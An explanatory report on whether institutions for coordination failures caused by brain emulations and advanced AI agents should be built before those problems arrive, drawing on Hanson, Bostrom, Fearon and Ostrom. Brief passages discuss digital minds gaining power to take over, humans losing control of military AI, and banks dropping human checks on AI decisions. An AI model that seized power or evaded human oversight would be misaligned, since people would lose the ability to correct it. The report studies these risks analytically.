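# Should institutions for coordination problems from advanced AI or brain emulations be built before the problems arrive?

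## What is the question, and what keeps today's coordination failures manageable?

A coordination problem arises when parties acting in their own interest produce a result that all of them like less than one they could have reached together. Overfishing is the usual example. Each boat gains by taking more fish, but the whole fleet ends up poorer. People deal with such problems through institutions, which are lasting sets of rules and the means of monitoring and enforcing them, such as a treaty body, a regulator or a property system.

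Many coordination problems do limited damage even where institutions are weak. People have few children and take years to raise them, they act slowly enough for others to notice, and governments need them to fill offices and armies. Nobody designed these limits, and advanced AI and whole-brain emulation could remove them. Advanced AI would be able to do most human intellectual work, including running firms, armies and governments. Today's AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on someone's behalf, are an early form of it. Whole-brain emulation, which much of the older literature calls "uploading", would be software that reproduces a particular human brain closely enough to think and act as that person would. Since the 1990s there has been a small literature on whether these technologies would make coordination problems unmanageable, and whether people should build institutions for them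 beforehand.

### Two questions

This report covers two separate questions. Would advanced AI or brain emulations make some coordination problems that are manageable now unmanageable? If so, should anyone set up early institutions, meaning ones that exist before the problem they are meant for appears? A coordination problem is manageable if existing or quickly built institutions can keep its damage limited and reversible.

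The discussion began with Hanson's *If Uploads Come First* (1994), which asked what would follow if brain emulations arrived before human-level AI and identified copying as the most dramatic consequence. Natural selection changes human values slowly because people reproduce slowly. Software can copy itself much faster, so selection among values could become a strong force again. Hanson advised accepting emulations, or at worst taxing them, rather than trying to delay or segregate them. He did not conclude that anyone should build safeguards in advance.

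The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew a more political conclusion from similar premises. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), he argued that if uncontrolled competition would lead to an outcome nobody wants, only a singleton could prevent it. A singleton is a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level. It need not be a world government. In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), Bostrom also counts a moral code that enforces itself, if it spreads to everyone. The alternative is a multipolar world, in which several independent powers remain and none can overrule the rest.

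The 2004 paper does not recommend a singleton. Its last page calls the choice of which policies to promote now "a separate question", and the division of the subject into two questions goes back to this remark. The reason it gives for caution is that a singleton would reduce some risks but raise others, including the risk of a global and permanent oppressive regime. Such a regime would be an example of lock-in, a state of affairs that has become very hard to change for a very long time.

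Later work moved gradually towards the second question. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argued that copying could also make some agreements easier to enforce, which complicates the first question. Five years later, the research group AI Impacts held a workshop on multipolar futures and published the participants' suggestions as a *List of multipolar research projects*. One project is to work out how to enforce property rights with the help of advanced AI, given "the opportunity to prepare ahead of time". Another is to find out whether one vote per person could survive in a world where resources turn quickly and cheaply into new agents. AI Impacts marked some projects on the list as concrete, with a method at hand, but not these two.

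The subject has since become more practical. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists creating norms, laws and institutions for the rights of digital beings among the "grand challenges" of a rapid advance in AI. In *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions*, Watney wants capable institutions built quickly and policy ideas worked out now, so that the ideas are ready when there is a chance to enact them.

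Even if the answer to the first question is yes, and copying or fast AI would make some problem unmanageable, an early institution helps only if it meets four conditions. People with power today must accept limits for the sake of a danger that many of them doubt. The institution's rules have to fit a problem that their drafters have never seen. It has to last until someone needs it, through years in which it has little to do and its budget is easy to cut. It also has to work better than what people could build later. Waiting has option value, the gain from keeping a choice open until more is known, and later builders may have better tools. Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* describes one such tool, trusted AI intermediaries that check whether the parties are keeping a deal and cannot pass on the secrets they see. If something like that arrives in time, an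 inspection body designed without it could turn out to be the wrong one.

But institutions have a lead time, the years between the first serious proposal and a working institution. If an institution takes fifteen years to build and the problem takes five to become severe, an institution started when the problem appears will be ready ten years too late. Watney's stock of prepared policies is a compromise between building early and waiting, since drafting a rule commits people to much less than enacting it.

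### When the threat of ending cooperation is enough

Cooperation often works without an enforcer, and knowing why helps us see what a new technology might upset. The standard model is the prisoner's dilemma. In one example, two states have each promised not to build a certain weapon, and each can keep the promise or cheat. The numbers below are their gains per year, with the first state's gain listed first.

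| | Second state keeps promise | Second state cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **First state keeps promise** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **First state cheats** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The four payoffs have conventional letters: T = 5 for cheating when the other state keeps the promise, R = 3 when both keep it, P = 1 when both cheat, and S = 0 for keeping it when the other cheats. Each state does better by cheating whatever the other does, getting 5 instead of 3 or 1 instead of 0. If they meet only once, both cheat and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each by keeping the promise.

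Most states, firms and neighbours deal with each other for years, and then a threat becomes available: if I catch you cheating, I stop cooperating for good. Whether it deters depends on how long cheating stays hidden. Call that time D, in years, and let each party discount the future at a rate r, so that a gain t years away is worth exp(−rt) of the same gain today. A party that keeps its promise forever receives R a year, worth R/r in total. A party that starts cheating today receives T a year until the other notices and P a year from then on, which is worth

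[T × (1 − exp(−rD)) + P × exp(−rD)] / r.

Keeping the promise is at least as good as cheating when R/r is no smaller than this. Rearranged, the condition is

exp(−rD) ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

With the payoffs above, the right-hand side is 2/4, or 0.5. Cheating therefore brings no net gain as long as D is at most ln 2 / r, which is about 6.9 years at a discount rate of 10% a year. The next table shows how this limit changes when one number varies and the others stay fixed.

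| Change | (T − R)/(T − P) | Longest D that still deters |
|---|---|---|
| None (r = 10%) | 0.5 | 6.9 years |
| r = 20% | 0.5 | 3.5 years |
| r = 100% | 0.5 | about 8 months |
| Gain from cheating rises to T = 6 | 0.6 | 5.1 years |
| Life after discovery improves to P = 2 | 0.67 | 4.1 years |
| Life after discovery improves to P = 3 | 1 | none |

The discount rate r reflects more than impatience. If there is a 10% chance each year that the relationship ends for some other reason, that chance adds to r and halves the tolerable delay. An economy with very fast returns also has a high r, so a technology that speeds everything up shortens the time inspectors have to detect cheating. Verification, which means checking that the parties to an agreement are doing what they promised, reduces D.

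The last row matters most for powerful technologies. The threat works only because the cheater is worse off after discovery than under the agreement. If a few years of hidden work would make the cheater so strong that it no longer needs anyone's cooperation, P rises to meet R, and cheating is worthwhile however short the delay before discovery. The condition does not include S, the victim's payoff, so the harm to the victim doesn't affect whether cheating is worthwhile. A technology could therefore make being cheated a catastrophe instead of a nuisance without giving the cheater any new reason to hold back.

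In some respects, the model makes cooperation easier than it is in reality. It assumes two players, certain discovery of cheating after D years and no known last day. If both sides know when the relationship will end, the threat of ending cooperation can't deter cheating on the last day. Both sides then expect cheating on that day whatever they do, so the threat can't deter it the day before either, and so on back to the first day. With many players, the threat is also poorly targeted, because ending cooperation punishes the honest players along with the cheat.

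### Why parties fail to agree at all

The calculation assumes there is an agreement to keep. Often the parties never reach one, even when fighting would badly hurt them both. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked how this can happen between leaders who reason well. He began with an example about money. Two parties can split $100 if they agree on the shares. Either can instead go to war, which costs each side $20 and gives each an even chance of taking everything. War is worth $50 − $20 = $30 to each, so any split that gives both sides more than $30 beats fighting. The costs of war thus create a range of deals that both should prefer to fighting.

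Fearon's first answer is that each side has private information and a reason to misrepresent it. Suppose each side is sure it would win. Each then values war at $80, and no split of $100 can satisfy both. They cannot both be right, so honest talk could correct the mistake. But a side that admits weakness gets a smaller share, so each has a motive to exaggerate its strength, and neither can trust what the other says.

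The second answer is the commitment problem, in which parties fail to reach a deal they would all prefer because they cannot assure each other that they will keep it later. Suppose in the example that the odds are even today, but one side is growing and will be certain to win next year, when it can reopen any settlement. War will then be worth $80 to it, so it will accept no less, leaving the declining side at most $20, compared with the $30 that side can expect from fighting now. Both would rather have a lasting even split than fight now, and the growing side would promise one, but nothing will hold it to the promise once it is strong. Fearon concludes that preventive wars between rational states come from this inability to commit, and that a shift in power is not enough by itself to cause one.

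Fearon also considered a third obstacle, issues that cannot be divided, such as which prince takes a throne. He found it less convincing because side payments or taking turns can usually divide them. Powell (2006) argued that these cases are really commitment problems too. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that the two remaining obstacles, information and commitment, create a significant risk of pre-emptive war as one state approaches AI far beyond human ability. It puts more weight on commitment. The argument resembles the $100 example, with a very steep shift in power.

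### A fishery without a central enforcer

A central authority can detect cheating and enforce agreements, but the political scientist Elinor Ostrom spent much of her career showing that there are other ways to do both, and that a central authority sometimes does them badly. Ostrom (1990), in *Reflections on the commons*, the opening chapter of *Governing the Commons*, gives the example of two herders who share a meadow. They earn 10 each if both limit their animals and nothing if both overgraze. If only one overgrazes, that herder earns 11 and the other loses 1. An authority that never makes mistakes can solve the problem by fining each overgrazer 2. But if it punishes the guilty only 70% of the time, and the innocent 30% of the time, both herders go back to overgrazing and end with −1.4 each on average, which is worse than having no authority. In this example, the authority has to be right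 more than 75% of the time to do any good. Institutions built early may struggle to be accurate enough, because their first inspectors would be looking for a kind of cheating that nobody has yet seen.

Ostrom's real case is the inshore fishery at Alanya, on the Turkish coast, which Fikret Berkes had studied. About 100 fishers worked there, mostly in boats of two or three people. By the early 1970s they were fighting over the best spots, sometimes violently, and the competition was raising everyone's costs. Members of the local cooperative, to which about half the fishers belonged, started experimenting with a way to share out the sites. After more than ten years of trial and error they had settled on these rules:

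- Each September the fishers list everyone with a licence, whether or not they belong to the cooperative, and all the usable sites, spaced so that a net at one does not block the fish heading for the next.
- They draw lots for their starting sites.
- From September to January every boat moves one site east each day. After January, when the fish turn back, the boats move west until May.

Everyone gets the same chance at the best places, and the system needs hardly any policing. The fisher whose turn it is at a good site arrives early in the morning, so anyone who sneaks in meets the person with the most reason to object. The others back the rightful holder because their own turn will come. Ostrom reports that the few violations were settled in the coffeehouse. In the model above, D at Alanya is a matter of hours, while the limit is measured in years. Kaivanto (2018) analysed such lotteries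 as a correlated equilibrium, in which a shared random draw assigns each player an action and nobody gains by ignoring it while the others comply. Kaivanto found that the lotteries are fair and also raise the fishery's expected total value.

The state had some role in the fishery. National law gave cooperatives a say over "local arrangements", and the fishers left a copy of their list with the mayor and the local gendarme each year. But SES Library's *Alanya Coastal Fishery*, a case file from Arizona State University, reports that the agreement is not legally binding and that the cooperative has neither the authority nor the money to govern every fisher. Social pressure backs the rules, with an occasional threat of violence. According to the same file, a slight change in water temperature or nutrients could make the system collapse suddenly, and no later data were found on how it has fared.

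The fishers at Alanya began working out their rules only after the trouble had started, and it took them a decade of trial and error. They could not have drawn their map of fishing sites without years on the water. They succeeded because they had time to learn. Ten years of quarrels lost them money and caused bad feeling, but the fish and the town survived. One reason Ostrom gives for other groups' failures is that outside changes may come too fast for a group to adjust its rules.

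### The restraints

The fishers of Alanya were few, they knew one another, and their number could not double in a month. These are examples of restraints, which are facts about people or technology that limit the damage of a coordination failure without anyone having designed them to. Six restraints recur in the literature, and each keeps some present-day problem small.

Hanson and Bostrom start with slow human reproduction as a limit on today's coordination failures. A couple can have about one child a year, and a child needs around fifteen years to reach sexual maturity. This protects shared budgets. If a state supports every child whose parents cannot, a group could in principle multiply at other people's expense, but only slowly. Bostrom cites the Hutterites, a religious community whose women had nine children on average, close to the upper end of what human groups have managed. Even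 at that rate, a population needs more than a decade to double, which gives voters time to change the rules.

Income above subsistence gives people and countries room to turn down an advantage. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, gives the example of nuclear power, which many countries restrict more heavily than fossil fuels although it is generally safer. On this account, these countries lose some output and have more pollution, with little further consequence. If they were barely surviving, competition from a rival without the restriction could destroy them. The same slack softens races to the bottom in working hours or safety standards, because a firm or country that keeps the higher standard loses some profit but usually survives. Assadi expects the slack to be temporary, since income per head must stop growing if a fixed stock of resources can yield only so much wealth. The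 slack also depends on the first restraint. Average income has risen because the economy has grown faster than the population, so anything that lets population outgrow the economy would remove both restraints.

The third restraint is that the actors who can do the most harm tend to be few and identifiable. Ostrom takes this point from the economist Mancur Olson, who held that small groups often manage to provide for their common interest and large ones do not. He left the case of medium-sized groups open, arguing that the outcome there depends less on the number of members than on how noticeable each one's actions are. The spread of nuclear weapons is a present-day example. A bomb programme needs scarce material and large plants, so only states have built one, and other governments can identify every state that has. Controlling the spread would be a very different problem if any of several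 million people could build a bomb at home.

Most citizens of a dictatorship may want the ruler gone, but each risks prison by moving first, which is a coordination problem. The damage is limited because the ruler needs people to make arrests and collect taxes, and those people can refuse, work badly or leave. For example, a defeated president who orders the army to cancel an election depends on thousands of soldiers who may not obey. Shulman shows the importance of this dependence by imagining a government without it, which copies a single loyal mind as often as needed to staff the army, the police and the civil service.

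Change has mostly been slow enough for rules to follow. The conflict over nets at Alanya grew over years, as more boats joined, and the fishers had time to get their rules wrong and try again. *If we design our institutional operating systems correctly*, an essay published by Imagining the Digital Future, complains that regulation is always a few steps behind. That is fair, but a few steps behind has often been close enough. Change has also been fast enough to limit competition. Assadi argues that the practices that win under one technology currently have no time to displace all the others before the next technology arrives. Hanson made much the same point about values in 1994. Coordination failures have therefore stayed manageable partly because technology has changed slowly enough for lawmakers to follow but too fast for selection to eliminate all the losing practices. If everything sped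 up at once, that balance might not last.

The sixth is mortality. Every dictator's rule has so far been limited by death, and successors often disagree with the dead about what the country is for, so one-man rule has not become lock-in. Death also destroys information. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* notes that for most of history each generation passed on what it knew with errors, and that even writing conveys only a little of what its author thought. Advanced AI or emulation could preserve whole minds, which could then be asked what they would have wanted. However, turnover also makes agreements easier to break, by the condition derived above, because a leader who expects to be gone in a few years discounts the future steeply. Longer-lived rulers might keep their treaties better, but they would be much harder to remove.

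Even with these restraints, today's world is not well coordinated. Governments signed a convention on climate change in 1992, but global emissions are higher now than they were then. Assadi describes the failure to disarm nuclear states as a collective action problem and suggests that similar arguments apply to climate change and pandemics. Arms races face both of Fearon's obstacles, because each side hides what it has and neither can credibly promise what it will do once it is ahead. Speed and secrecy explain little of the failure on climate change, which has unfolded openly over decades. Punishment is the weak restraint there, because a government that responds to another's broken pledge by burning more coal harms itself and every country that kept its word. Much of the damage from warming is also irreversible on any timescale that matters to people now alive, so climate change already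 counts as at least partly unmanageable by the definition given earlier, even with all six restraints in place.

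## What would change if minds could be copied?

Today a firm that needs another experienced lawyer has to hire one from another employer or wait years while one trains. If its lawyer were an emulation, the firm could copy it as soon as it had a spare computer, and the copy would start out knowing everything the original knew. Hanson based his account of an emulation economy on this difference, and most of his reasoning is ordinary economics.

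### Why wages would fall and output would soar

In 1994, Hanson gave the example of an emulated contract lawyer who has no particular wish for more people like herself. Someone offers to pay for a copy, which would start without the original's job, spouse or possessions. She agrees if she expects the copy to earn enough for its life to be worth living. If wages are well above that level, the copy can borrow the price of its hardware and repay the loan from its earnings, so nobody has to give it money. Each new copy adds to the supply of contract lawyers and lowers their wage a little. Copying stops when the wage only just covers a copy's costs plus the least it will accept. Most lawyers could refuse to be copied without changing the result, because copies of a few willing ones could fill the whole market.

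In an interview with Gizmodo, Hanson broke the final wage into three parts: the cost of renting and running the hardware, the cost of training divided by the number of trained copies, and whatever extra it takes to get two good emulations to compete for the job. Suppose the hardware and power cost $5,000 a year, and training a lawyer costs $1 million, or $100 per copy across 10,000 copies. The wage would then settle a little above $5,000 a year, and a human who needs $20,000 a year couldn't live on a lawyer's pay.

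In *The Age of Em*, a book-length version of the scenario, Hanson (2016) expects almost all wages to fall to within about four times the cost of hardware once emulations of a thousand competing people exist, along with a thousand useful tweaks to their minds. He calls such wages Malthusian, after the economist Thomas Malthus, who thought population growth would keep pulling workers back towards subsistence. Most people before the industrial era lived on wages like these.

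But total output would grow faster. The world economy now doubles about every fifteen years, according to *Brain emulation economies* (2015), a short essay by Hanson. We can build machines quickly, but we can't produce skilled workers to run them as quickly, so each extra machine adds less than the one before. Factories that made emulation hardware would produce workers as fast as machines, which would remove this limit on growth until land and raw materials ran short. The essay concludes that output might double in a month, a week or even less. The book's estimate is a few weeks, based partly on how long today's factories take to make products equal to their own mass.

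Other economists support the claim about growth more firmly than the one about wages. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviews models in which machines can do all the work of production, including making more machines. In these models, growth rises dramatically and labour's share of income falls. Wages could rise or fall, depending partly on returns to scale and on how much natural resources matter.

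Hanson's conclusions depend on cheap hardware, people who are willing to have copies of themselves work for little pay, and open competition with light regulation. He also assumed that emulations would arrive while other kinds of AI were less than halfway to human ability. That order now looks unlikely. *Artificial Persons* (Howells-Whitaker and Lazar, 2026) describes AI agents that already reason well across many fields and pursue long tasks with little guidance. Even if emulations came first, they might not stay dominant for long. Salamon argued in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI* that emulated researchers would design AI faster than human researchers could.

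The argument about wages still holds when the order changes, because it depends only on the workers being software, whether or not they are copied from brains. Hanson's many predictions about the copies' families, religion and tastes depend on the copies being human, so they no longer hold. He never claimed great accuracy. Scott Alexander's *Book Review* quotes Hanson's estimate that the analysis would usefully inform at least 30% of future situations if his assumptions held, and at least 10% without that condition.

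### Which restraints would go

If minds could be copied, slow reproduction would no longer limit population growth. Most copies, and humans who live by wages alone, would lose any income above subsistence. Hanson expects people who own shares and land to grow richer as wages fall. In 1994, the closest he came to proposing an early institution was a market where people could exchange part of their future wages for shares in investment funds before those wages collapsed.

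Lawmakers would have less time to respond to change. If output doubled monthly, the economy would double twelve times while a parliament took a year to pass a law. Death would no longer limit anyone's rule, because a backup could take over. Hanson thinks that minds become inflexible after a few centuries of experience, but whoever held the archived copies could restart a younger one. Rulers would also depend less on other people's cooperation because, as Shulman argued, copies of one loyal mind could fill every post.

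Copying would have a less predictable effect on the restraint that dangerous actors are few and easy to identify. Hanson expects most wages to go to the thousand most productive "clans", his word for all the copies of one person, so these clans might be fewer and better known than today's large firms. But a population would be much easier to hide. His 1994 paper describes billions of miniature emulations living in a single high-rise building, and an inspector looking for an army would have to search data centres instead of barracks.

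### A guaranteed income that lasts ten days

Bostrom claimed in 2004 that a programme guaranteeing every emulation a minimum income, with no limit on copying, would very quickly go bankrupt even if the economy grew at a stellar rate. We can work out how quickly. Suppose the guarantee is a fixed sum per copy and costs 0.1% of output at the start. Output doubles every 30 days and the number of copies doubles every day. After t days the programme takes a share of output equal to

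0.1% × 2^(t − t/30).

| Day | Share of output |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 5 | 2.9% |
| 7 | 11% |
| 9 | 42% |
| 10 | 81% |
| 10.3 | 100% |

Halfway through, the programme still looks affordable. Starting it at a hundredth of the size would delay the day the money runs out by only a week. Faster economic growth would hardly help. If output doubled weekly, the money would run out on day 12. If a human community doubled every twelve years in an economy that doubled every fifteen, the same programme would take about 600 years to grow from 0.1% of output to all of it.

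If factories can only double the stock of hardware each month, the number of copies can't double each day for long at full speed. But it could keep doubling for longer if the copies ran more slowly. Hanson estimates that the cost of running an emulation is roughly proportional to its speed, down to at least a millionth of human speed. A thousand copies could therefore share one machine, each thinking at a thousandth of the normal rate, and the programme fails because it would owe each of them a full income.

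In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) ask what we would do if people could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden debris into a reactor. We would probably set quotas, or require parents to post a bond large enough to meet the child's needs. They think similar rules for digital minds could be acceptable for the same reason. Such a rule would be simple to draft, but ten days is too short to notice the problem, debate it and pass a law. This seems to me the clearest case that copying provides for building an institution early. The people who build it only need to attach a condition to a benefit before anyone can exploit it.

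### How soon cheating must come to light

Treaty inspectors would also have less time to detect cheating. In the earlier weapons example, cheating had to be detected within ln 2 / r, which is 6.9 years at a discount rate r of 10%. If money doubles every month, a gain that arrives a month late is worth half as much, so r is ln 2 per month and the limit is one month. Hanson argues that market interest rates should rise with the speed of minds if faster minds can build wealth faster, which is a reason to expect r to keep up with growth. Inspecting each site once a year would be enough to meet the 6.9-year limit but far too infrequent for a limit of one month.

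This result depends on payoffs staying the same size. If the benefits of keeping an agreement grew along with the economy, growth would cancel most of the discounting, and the limit could remain several years. A trade pact between two growing partners might work that way. An arms agreement is less likely to, because a side that secretly got one month ahead would have twice its rival's output, a lead that takes fifteen years of growth today.

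### Counting votes

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, in *The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood* (2023), imagines a humanlike AI that can divide and merge at will, which he calls a "fission-fusion monster". If each copy gets a vote, the monster can divide before an election and merge afterwards. If it doubled daily, it would outnumber ten million human voters in 24 days, less time than many election campaigns last. The copies could run very slowly, since they only have to vote.

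Several repairs are possible, and each has a cost:

- **Divide the vote.** Shulman and Bostrom suggest that anyone who makes copies might have to share their own voting power with them. Copying then gains nothing. But in *Ideas wanted*, a discussion of emulation democracy on LessWrong, one participant pointed out that a hundredth of a person's property and social guarantees may be too little to live on. The rule also has no answer for a newly designed mind that is nobody's copy.
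- **Give each lineage one vote.** A commenter in *Superintelligence 18*, an online reading group on Bostrom's later book, proposed treating all the descendants of one mind as a single citizen, responsible for its own members' upkeep. Others asked when a copy has changed enough to leave, and who protects it from the rest of its lineage until then.
- **Weight votes by speed.** Hanson thinks one vote per emulation would work badly and that this alternative is feasible, although it needs intrusive monitoring. Speed costs money, so it would also give the rich more votes.

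Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that an AI system could in principle become a person with valid claims on the state, but that it would still be a mistake to extend human rights to it unchanged, partly because it could split and merge. On their view, equal standing doesn't require identical rules. That is compatible with any of these repairs but doesn't settle which is best.

### Slow owners among fast minds

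Voting rules matter to human owners because a majority can rewrite property law, and humans who could no longer earn wages would be living off their property. Shulman and Bostrom note that if digital minds were a large majority, ordinary democratic principles would give them control over both taxes and property.

Hanson expects humans to be like today's retirees, whom working people rarely rob. His 1994 paper explains why a stronger group might hold back. If short people killed all the tall people, blond people might be next, and nobody could be sure where the killing would end. Violence is also more common between separated groups than between mixed ones. He therefore wanted emulations to live among humans and to borrow, lend and trade through the same institutions, and he warned against treating emulations as property. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also gives reasons for letting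 digital people own property and make contracts, but warns that some rights could make a takeover easier by giving digital people more legitimate power.

To keep their shares throughout the emulation era, human shareholders would have to hold them for what emulations would experience as one or two thousand years. Hanson's typical emulation thinks a thousand times faster than a human, and he guesses that the era might last a year or two by the calendar. Participants in the AI Impacts workshop wondered whether anyone could keep their shares that long, and suggested looking at the record of past expropriations. But Hanson expects emulations to retire to slow speeds themselves, which would give fast workers a selfish reason to protect slow owners, whereas a superintelligent AI with no retirement ahead of it would not have that reason.

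Humans might need only a tiny share of total wealth. Shulman and Bostrom compare giving digital minds everything with giving them 99.99% and leaving humans 0.01%. Because total wealth would be so large, they think humans could do at least 90% as well with 0.01% as with everything, and digital minds would give up almost nothing. Both sides should want that deal, but it has the structure of Fearon's commitment problem, because humans would trade away power now for a promise they could not enforce later.

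### Bostrom's two scenarios

The copies discussed so far have been people with fairly ordinary tastes. Bostrom asked how competition would affect those tastes and the minds that have them.

In his first scenario, emulations learn to connect parts of their minds to parts of other minds. An emulation that needs to do its accounts rents an arithmetic module instead of knowing arithmetic. Later it rents a language module, and then an executive module that makes its personal decisions. Modules built to a common standard work together better and earn more, so they spread. Emulations that still do everything themselves gradually lose out to more efficient rivals. The result could be a rich and intricate society in which nothing is conscious.

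In the second scenario, the workers stay conscious but never stop working. Humour, friendship, art and play disappear because they take time away from production, and life becomes repetitive drudgery for tiny gains in output.

Bostrom argues that both should be taken seriously, even though two centuries of competition have brought higher incomes and more leisure, because present prosperity is an evolutionary disequilibrium. A man who wanted as many descendants as possible would donate to sperm banks as often as he could, yet few men do. Human desires evolved in a world without contraception or sperm banks, and they no longer push people to have as many children as they could support. If technology stood still for long enough, selection would favour people who wanted large families for their own sake, and population would catch up with income. Malthus has looked wrong because selection hasn't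 had time to work and because humans breed slowly. Copying would remove both obstacles, so the prosperity of the last two centuries is weak evidence about what would happen once minds could be copied.

One reply is that play and art might survive as advertisements. A peacock's tail shows that its owner is healthy enough to grow it, and wit or music may do the same for people. Bostrom doubts this. Software doesn't need to attract mates, and auditors could inspect a mind directly, much as lenders now prefer bank statements to expensive watches. Some display is also wasteful, such as the ceremonies in which chiefs of the Kwakiutl, a people of the American Northwest, competed by destroying their own wealth.

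Bostrom does not predict either scenario and says there is no strong reason for or against assuming that evolution leads there by default. The second scenario looks easier to reach because it requires only selecting among existing people. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing on Econlib (2016), asked why employers wouldn't mostly copy the most robot-like humans, humble workaholics with little personal life. The first scenario requires minds that engineers can take apart. Hanson thinks brains are too complicated for that and expects emulations to keep all the main human capacities, with perhaps less interest in art, sex or parenting. The brain's complexity would not protect AI systems designed from scratch.

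### Would it be a failure?

Hanson accepts much of this picture but denies that it is a disaster. In the comments to *Superintelligence 18*, he argued that low wages are not slavery. He said that most people in history were poor, and that poor emulations would have no hunger, sickness or cold and could live in beautiful virtual surroundings. Another commenter answered that competition would eliminate any emulations distracted by their surroundings. Hanson agreed that the surroundings couldn't be too distracting, but thought they could still be luxurious.

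Hanson also expects most emulations to be temporary copies that end after a short task. Selection would favour minds that see ending this way as no worse than forgetting the end of a party. Such minds might sincerely approve of their lives, so whether the result is a coordination failure depends on whose preferences count. Many people alive today would call an economy of tireless, short-lived workers a failure, but it may not be one if the workers' preferences count too. Hanson compares people who reject this future to parents who disown their children, and asks them to look closely at the emulations' lives first. That request is reasonable if there is somebody whose life can be examined, but it doesn't address Bostrom's first scenario, in which there is nobody.

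Another reply, drawn from biology, is that fierce competition need not destroy variety or kindness. Plankton compete hard in fairly uniform water, yet no single species has replaced the rest. When one kind becomes common, others gain by exploiting its weaknesses, so its advantage shrinks. Human affection, loyalty and anger at cheats probably evolved under competition too, because groups whose members could trust one another did better.

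Variety alone does not guarantee good lives, since an ocean full of different plankton contains nothing we would recognise as one. The argument about cooperation is stronger, but it requires that the parties have roughly equal power, gains from trade, ways to catch cheats, and memories of who did what. It must also be too hard for them to calculate the best moment to betray each other, so that general rules such as "do not steal" are worth following. Copying threatens several of these conditions. One mind with a billion copies has no equals, and a mind that can split and merge can leave its reputation behind. If thinking took very few resources, it would also be easier to work out when betrayal is worthwhile. Competition might therefore preserve something like human values among many lineages of similar size, but destroy them where one lineage dominates.

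### If copying needs a licence, or hardware stays scarce

A limit on copying that governments could enforce would prevent most of this. Wages would stay above running costs, and a guaranteed income would remain affordable. Whoever held the licence for a copy would receive the difference between its wage and its running cost, so copies might still be poor if their owners held the licences. Hanson favoured a milder measure, a tax on copies that would pay people who lost their wages. He noted that, counted per copy, this would tax the poor to benefit the relatively rich.

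The main weakness of limits on copying is enforcement. Hanson thinks they would need strong global coordination and surveillance, which would be hard to manage. If one country allowed copying while its neighbours banned it, and its economy doubled every month, that economy would be about 4,000 times its original size after a year. Each government would fear being the last to allow copying, so licensing would itself be a coordination problem. This problem led Bostrom to the idea of a singleton.

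If running an emulation cost more than hiring a human, nobody would copy workers to save money. If emulations were cheap to run but factories could not make enough chips, willing copies would compete for the available machines and bid up the rent until it took nearly everything they earned. The copies would be as poor as in Hanson's world, but human wages would hold up because there would be too few copies to replace everyone. The economy also could not double monthly, so inspectors would have more time to catch cheats. The chip shortage would protect elections much less, because many slow copies could share one machine for as long as it takes to vote.

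## What changes when AI agents act and decide for people?

Emulations do not exist yet, but AI agents already write code, place orders and book appointments for people. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) cites a projection that one such agent, Anthropic's Claude Code, will write over 20% of the public changes on the code-sharing site GitHub by the end of 2026. Agents can weaken the restraints on coordination failures just by making decisions that people used to make, even if they don't resemble people or double in number every day.

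### More dealings than the rules allow for

Some rules work only because abusing them is tedious. Restaurants take bookings without a deposit because few diners would spend an afternoon calling every restaurant. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) points out that an AI assistant could reserve a table at all of them within minutes and let its user choose later. In a town with 50 restaurants of 40 tables each, 40 people with such assistants could reserve all 2,000 tables for Saturday night and use only 40. Other diners would stay at home, and the restaurants would lose almost all of the evening's business.

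A deposit would stop this once somebody noticed it, but noticing gets harder as agents multiply, because the number of pairs that could deal with each other grows faster than the number of agents. Ten people can form 45 pairs. If each of them runs ten agents, the hundred agents can form 4,950. The fishers at Alanya enforced their rota by seeing who was at which site, but nobody could watch dealings on this scale that way.

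Agents can also act faster than the people who supervise them. In the "flash crash" of May 2010, a case Hammond and colleagues discuss, automated trading helped push American share prices down sharply and then most of the way back up in about half an hour. Regulators could hardly have met in that time, let alone agreed on a response. Stock exchanges later added automatic halts for individual shares so that the response would be as fast as the trading.

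### Why firms and states hand over decisions

Imagine two banks whose staff check every loan that an AI system recommends. One bank drops the check and starts answering applicants in a minute instead of a week. It wins customers, so the other bank drops its check too. The customers then divide between the banks much as before, but both banks now risk mistakes that nobody catches. This is the prisoner's dilemma again, because each bank would have kept its check if it could have relied on the other to do the same.

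Competitive pressure can begin well before AI works alone. *Who's in Charge?*, a 2026 study of disempowerment in real AI use, predicts that people will first compete against teams of humans and AI assistants. If those teams are more efficient, they can win even when their work departs from their human members' values.

A regulator could require both banks to keep the check, but no regulator has authority over states. If one army's AI picks targets in seconds, a rival that waits for an officer's approval may lose its weapons before the officer answers. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that human control over such systems could shrink so subtly that nobody notices until it is gone.

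Some evidence on how people behave under this pressure comes from Intelligence Rising, a tabletop game in which players lead governments and AI companies. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games played between 2020 and 2024. The companies generally raced, and they stressed safety to governments but often neglected it internally. Government policy was slow and mostly reactive. Races often ended with the losing bloc using military force to stop the winner from deploying its AI. Players did sometimes agree to slow down, usually after governments intervened, but deception was common. Good endings almost always required cooperation between players with strong reasons to compete.

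This evidence comes from the recollections of three facilitators. Because the designers built the game around a race, it can show what people tend to do once they are in a race, but not how likely a race is.

### When institutions no longer need people

Rulers have had a reason to treat citizens well because they need people to work and fight, and people can refuse. The computer scientist David Duvenaud, in an interview with Robert Wiblin, argued that countries that gave ordinary people schooling and political rights gained stronger armies and richer economies. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," he said. If AI could do the work and the fighting more cheaply, citizens could only campaign for a share of what the machines produce. A government that granted them a large share would bear a cost that a harsher rival avoided.

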